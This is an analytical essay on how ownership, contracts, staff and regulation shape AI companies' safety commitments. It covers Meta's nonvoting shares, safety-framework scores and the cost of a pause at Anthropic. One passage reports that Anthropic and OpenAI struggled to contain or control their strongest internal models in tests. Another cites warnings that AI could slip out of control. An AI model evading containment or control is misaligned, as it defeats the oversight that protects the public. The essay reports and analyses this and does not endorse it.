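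Meta announced a plan for nonvoting Class C shares the same month. Hoffman (2026) explained in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that Zuckerberg could use them to buy companies, recruit AI researchers or raise cash without diluting his control. In June, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) had described in *Controllers Unbound* how a founder can also use such shares to cash out. The company gives every shareholder new nonvoting shares in proportion to their holdings, and the founder sells his new shares. If Meta issued one new share for each existing one and Zuckerberg sold all of his new shares, his ownership would fall from 13.5% to about 6.8%. After two more rounds he would own 1.7% but still have as many votes as before.

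Union pension funds and other shareholders sued Zuckerberg and Meta's directors to block a plan to issue non-voting shares. They wrote in their complaint that Zuckerberg "has always been fixated with his control", as quoted in Dina's *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (2026). They accused an independent committee of failing to examine the plan properly, and estimated that he could immediately sell about $23.8 billion of the new shares, according to 金融界's *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元* (2026) ("Meta postpones nonvoting Class C shares over shareholder lawsuit; had planned to raise $97.5 billion"). Meta answered that the shares would benefit all its investors by giving it more ways to raise money for AI.

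The court first set a hearing for early January 2027 because Meta's share plan was due to take effect on 19 January, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. Meta then put the plan on hold. A trial in April will now decide the matter (Scott, 2026, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta*).

Meta announced in October that it would raise $97.5 billion by selling stock, and Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, expected it to need several times that. But Zuckerberg could keep his voting majority without nonvoting shares. Based on April's share counts, Meta could sell about 1.2 billion more ordinary shares before his share of the votes fell to half. It would need to sell that many to raise $97.5 billion only if the price were about $82 a share, far below the market price. The plan for nonvoting shares would help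 him more if he wanted to sell his own stock, for instance to pay a wealth tax, a possibility Dina mentions.

In *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote*, Libbey (2026) argued that shareholders should decide. Zuckerberg has 60.6% of the votes, so a shareholder vote would have little effect unless Meta excluded his shares.

Neither lawsuit is about safety. If Meta's shareholders win, Zuckerberg will keep his voting majority, and they will have no more say over Meta's AI models than they do now. Founders who arrange permanent control before their company goes public, as Anthropic's did, are less exposed to this kind of lawsuit because public investors know the terms when they buy.

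### Do missions drift towards profit?

A company can drift from its mission without anyone deciding to abandon it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, examines how this can happen at OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, after Microsoft and the staff put pressure on the board, is a good example.

Drift requires only that concessions be easier to make than to reverse. Each concession might look reasonable to the people making it. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of permanently giving up a particular safeguard in each funding round. The chance that it still has the safeguard is about 33% after five rounds (0.8^5) and 11% after ten (0.8^10).

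But companies sometimes get safeguards back, as OpenAI did when two attorneys general made it keep its charity in control. So drift is not inevitable if an outsider has the power and a reason to resist it.

A founder with a majority of the votes can refuse what investors ask for, but can still face pressure from employees and suppliers, who don't need votes to influence the company. Founders can also drift from their own commitments, as Musk did when xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status.

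Fried and Reiter have almost the opposite worry, that guardians whom investors can't remove may harm both the investors and the mission. But making guardians removable would give investors the influence that drift theorists warn about. Neither side has much evidence. Fried and Reiter's only completed example is an ice-cream maker, and the evidence of drift at AI companies so far comes mostly from OpenAI.

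### Whether company law is the right tool

Some scholars doubt that any arrangement of votes and boards can control the risks of AI. In a *Harvard Business Review* article on OpenAI's crisis, the law professor Roberto Tallarita warned that once an AI system was out of control, even a board that cared about safety would be too late to "pull the plug", according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). He thought good governance could help for a while but was no "long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, also put outside regulation first and warned against letting companies undermine it.

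Gadinis (2026) gives company law more credit, arguing in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* that it already regulates AI. He points out that Musk took his dispute with Altman to court, not to Congress. But he doesn't want to leave AI safety to founders. On the day of the verdict, he published an article titled *Musk vs. Altman: AI safety cannot be one man's job*.

Gadinis is right that company and charity law have produced results while broader rules were missing. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release because two state officials used their powers over charities. But courts can only decide the cases people are entitled to bring. Musk's case ended on a question of dates, and the Cloudflare and Meta cases are about who gets to sell stock. A regulator could address the danger itself and apply the same rule to every competitor.

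Founders would still matter under such a regulator. The regulator would depend partly on what companies chose to tell it, and a founder with most of the votes greatly influences how candid a company is and how hard it lobbies against the rules.

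## How well safety commitments hold, and what weakens them

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their AI became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, a charity appoints OpenAI's, and founders have about half the votes at Google and a clear majority at Meta. Since these companies are controlled in such different ways, the form of control probably wasn't the main cause. All four compete with one another, and a founder's voting power doesn't remove that pressure.

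### Three attempts to keep score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject, and firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies could have promised far more by copying the others, since a framework that combined the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

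These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. xAI had promised to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a report on them. Grok 4 also exceeded limits on hacking ability that xAI had set in its draft framework, and a month later xAI published a final version without those limits. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

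The White House collected a broader set of promises from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and scores each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

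Companies that disclosed nothing were counted as failing, although a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some high scores were also misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produced either.

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most recent and the broadest of the three studies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The highest overall grade was C+, and the highest grade for plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities was D+. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists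 broadly agree that it is safe, so the grades depend partly on whether companies agree with campaigners.

| Company | Main source of control | Safety framework | White House promises | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust | 34% | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Charity | 33% | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Two founders with about half the votes | 20% | 77% (Google) | C (2.01) |
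| Meta | One founder | 21% | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | One founder | 16% | Not a signatory | F (0.65) |

### Whether the scores follow ownership

The two companies with a trust or a charity above them take the top two places in every column. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If ownership had no effect, a given pair out of five companies would still take the top two places one time in ten. The three studies also aren't separate tests, because they graded the same companies, often on the same documents. The index also counts a company's legal structure among its governance indicators, but judging by the published letter grades, the order of these five companies would be the same without the governance area.

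The founders' beliefs could explain both the structures and the scores. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about dangerous AI before they chose a legal form, and that worry would probably have led them to write longer safety policies at an ordinary company too.

Founder control by itself makes little visible difference. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, where no founder has a majority of the votes, scored 18%, 18% and 16% for their frameworks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored between 16% and 21%. A single founder controls Meta and another controls xAI, but between the last two editions of the index Meta rose from D to D+ and xAI fell from D to F. A public purpose in the charter also guarantees little. Inflection, a public benefit corporation, scored 37% on the White House promises, but by then most of its staff had been at Microsoft for months.

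Anthropic earned all three of its scores before its founders gained 50.1% of the vote, so none of these studies tests its current structure.

### Votes, suppliers, staff and rivals

When a founder controls a company, shareholders can't replace its directors or force it to release a model. But this guards against the pressure with the weakest record of harming safety commitments, since it is hard to find a case in which shareholders' votes caused a company to drop one. Anthropic weakened its pause promise before it listed its shares, and OpenAI's investors had no vote on its directors when the company fell short on its promise of computing power.

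Suppliers that also invest in an AI company can influence it without votes, as at Anthropic, where their Class N shares carry none. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and that Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon would get about three dollars in sales for every dollar of its total investment. Up to $20 billion of Amazon's money depends on milestones, and if these include sales or growth, a safety pause could delay it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon also provides a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power.

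Anthropic's cloud contracts oblige it to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. During a pause, Anthropic would be paying for chips it wasn't using, while the suppliers would lose little at first because they would still collect their minimum payments. Google might even gain, since customers tired of waiting for a new Claude model could switch to Gemini. The contracts therefore create pressure against pausing even if no supplier urges Anthropic to hurry. A founder who controlled every shareholder vote would face the same pressure, because the company would still owe the money.

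Staff paid in shares lose money when a delay lowers the share price, and they can leave. Founder control doesn't stop them from leaving, as Murati found at Thinking Machines Lab, but it does prevent them from forcing a change of leadership unless the founder gives in.

Competition is the pressure on safety commitments with the clearest record. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the danger of their own models against what competitors' models can already do. The index's reviewers objected to the same practice, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Competition also affects the money available for safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, and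 thought that competitors' lower prices might be the reason. A founder with secure control can choose to accept such losses but can't eliminate them.

### What a delay would cost

If Anthropic found something dangerous in a better model and held it back for three months, and the delay stopped growth for that quarter, the company would forgo about $7.6 billion in revenue. This estimate assumes that revenue would otherwise have grown by 45% from $16.8 billion, the third-quarter growth rate and revenue that Vinn (2026) reported in October 2026 in *Anthropic’s Q3 revenue surges 45% to nearly $17 billion*. The company's amended prospectus later put revenue at $17 billion and growth at about 47%, which raises the estimate to $8 billion.

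This estimate assumes that all the growth comes from new models, that existing customers stay, and that growth would otherwise have continued at 47% a quarter. The last assumption probably makes the estimate too high, because growth had already slowed from 144% in the previous quarter. Assuming that existing customers stay could make it too low if some left for a competitor.

The delay would also cost Anthropic revenue after it ended. If growth resumed at the old rate, Anthropic would stay one quarter behind where it would have been. With starting revenue *R* and quarterly growth *g*, it would forgo *R* × ((1 + *g*)⁴ − 1) in revenue over four quarters.

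| Quarterly growth without the delay | Forgone in the first quarter | Forgone over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | $8.0 billion | $62 billion |
| 20% | $3.4 billion | $18 billion |
| 10% | $1.7 billion | $8 billion |

Losing $8 billion in sales would reduce Anthropic's profit by less than $8 billion, because it could also cut some costs. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15%, so if costs fell in line with revenue, it would lose $1.2 billion in profit. The loss would be larger than that because so much of its computing power is under contract. But Anthropic was also renting extra capacity on short and expensive terms, and it could stop doing that during a pause.

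Anthropic could easily afford one lost quarter. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, 18 times the $8 billion estimate. It has since sold shares to the public.

A longer standstill would be harder to afford because of Anthropic's computing contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, it would almost cover the first year's commitments, and Anthropic's cash could pay the staff. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, the remaining $381 billion falls due over the following three and a quarter years, averaging $117 billion a year. Revenue would then have to be 72% above its present level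 just to pay for computing.

Anthropic might be able to cancel some compute contracts, as it can with SpaceX's, or resell the capacity. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments are fixed. The company can afford to delay a model, but it has signed contracts that only a much larger business could pay for. Any pause long enough to solve a hard safety problem would make those contracts hard to pay for.

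### Staff who think the models are unsafe

Employees helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023, but they can also press for caution. On 24 November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

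OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. That is right, and it means that commitments that apply only to release don't cover the risks of internal use. According to the index, OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing its model only after "some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed when outside tests took place relative to its own use of a model.

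In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told employees who prioritize safety to quit. There is a good case for leaving, because safety researchers make a company look responsible and help it recruit, but few of them can stop a release or, as Jan Leike found at OpenAI, even get the computing power they were promised. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew public attention to the danger, and Amodei called for a slowdown within days, though the resignation may not have prompted his call.

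The main objection to resigning over safety is that if only the careful people leave, the company can still train its models but has fewer people to test them. The staff revolt at OpenAI worked because nearly everyone joined it, and safety staff are too few to have the same effect on their own. Those who stay see new models before outsiders do and can speak up, as Evan Hubinger has at Anthropic.

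How much employees can achieve by staying depends on whether they can object safely. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Even the best policies scored at or near zero for how the company would investigate a report. According to the reviewers, Meta has enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

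Whether to stay or leave probably depends on the job. People who make models more capable add to the danger directly, so their leaving is more likely to slow its growth. People who test models do some good if somebody acts on the results. Staying is easiest to defend for someone who can point to a decision that changed because they objected.

### Who could enforce a promise

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and rated the companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. Rost's test of accountability has three parts: outsiders can see what the company does, a competent body can make the company explain itself, and that body can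 impose consequences. The ratings are one person's judgement, but the test is useful for comparing remedies. The US Food and Drug Administration passed all three parts, because it can recall a medical device that uses AI or withdraw permission to sell it.

Published records of decisions would meet the first part. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to write down, before each major decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse it. The records would cover choices made long before release, such as which incidents to class as minor. An outside supervisor would read everything, and the public would get a summary that left out the objectors' names. A company could start keeping these records immediately, but nobody could make it continue, or check that the records were honest, until a contract or a law gave the supervisor the right to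 do so. A listed company such as Anthropic would at least risk a lawsuit from investors if it published something false.

Outside evaluators could make a company explain itself if they were independent. The index's reviewers found that almost no company gets an independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, who may want to be hired again. Amodei and Altman have promised evaluators much better access, but either could withdraw it. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits, which would give auditors a role that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. But an auditor could only report a danger, unless the law or a contract also let it delay a release.

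California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers their internal use of models, and it sets a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. The state's attorney general can sue to collect the fine. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, and the fine is far less than the $8 billion that a three-month delay might cost. A public finding that a company had broken its commitments could hurt it more than the fine. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, because a framework full of terms like "may" and "as appropriate" is very hard to violate.

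European penalties are large enough to matter. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That is less than the estimated cost of a delay, but more than the profit at stake if costs fell with revenue. Losing European customers could cost far more than the fine.

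Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If the court ordered all five to stop, none could use the others' continued work as an excuse to carry on, though the order would not bind developers in China.

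The nonprofits will have trouble getting that far. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, which requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves have lost money or property. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry when Congress has chosen not to. The complaint uses the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity as evidence against them. If that works, other executives will have a reason to keep such warnings to themselves.
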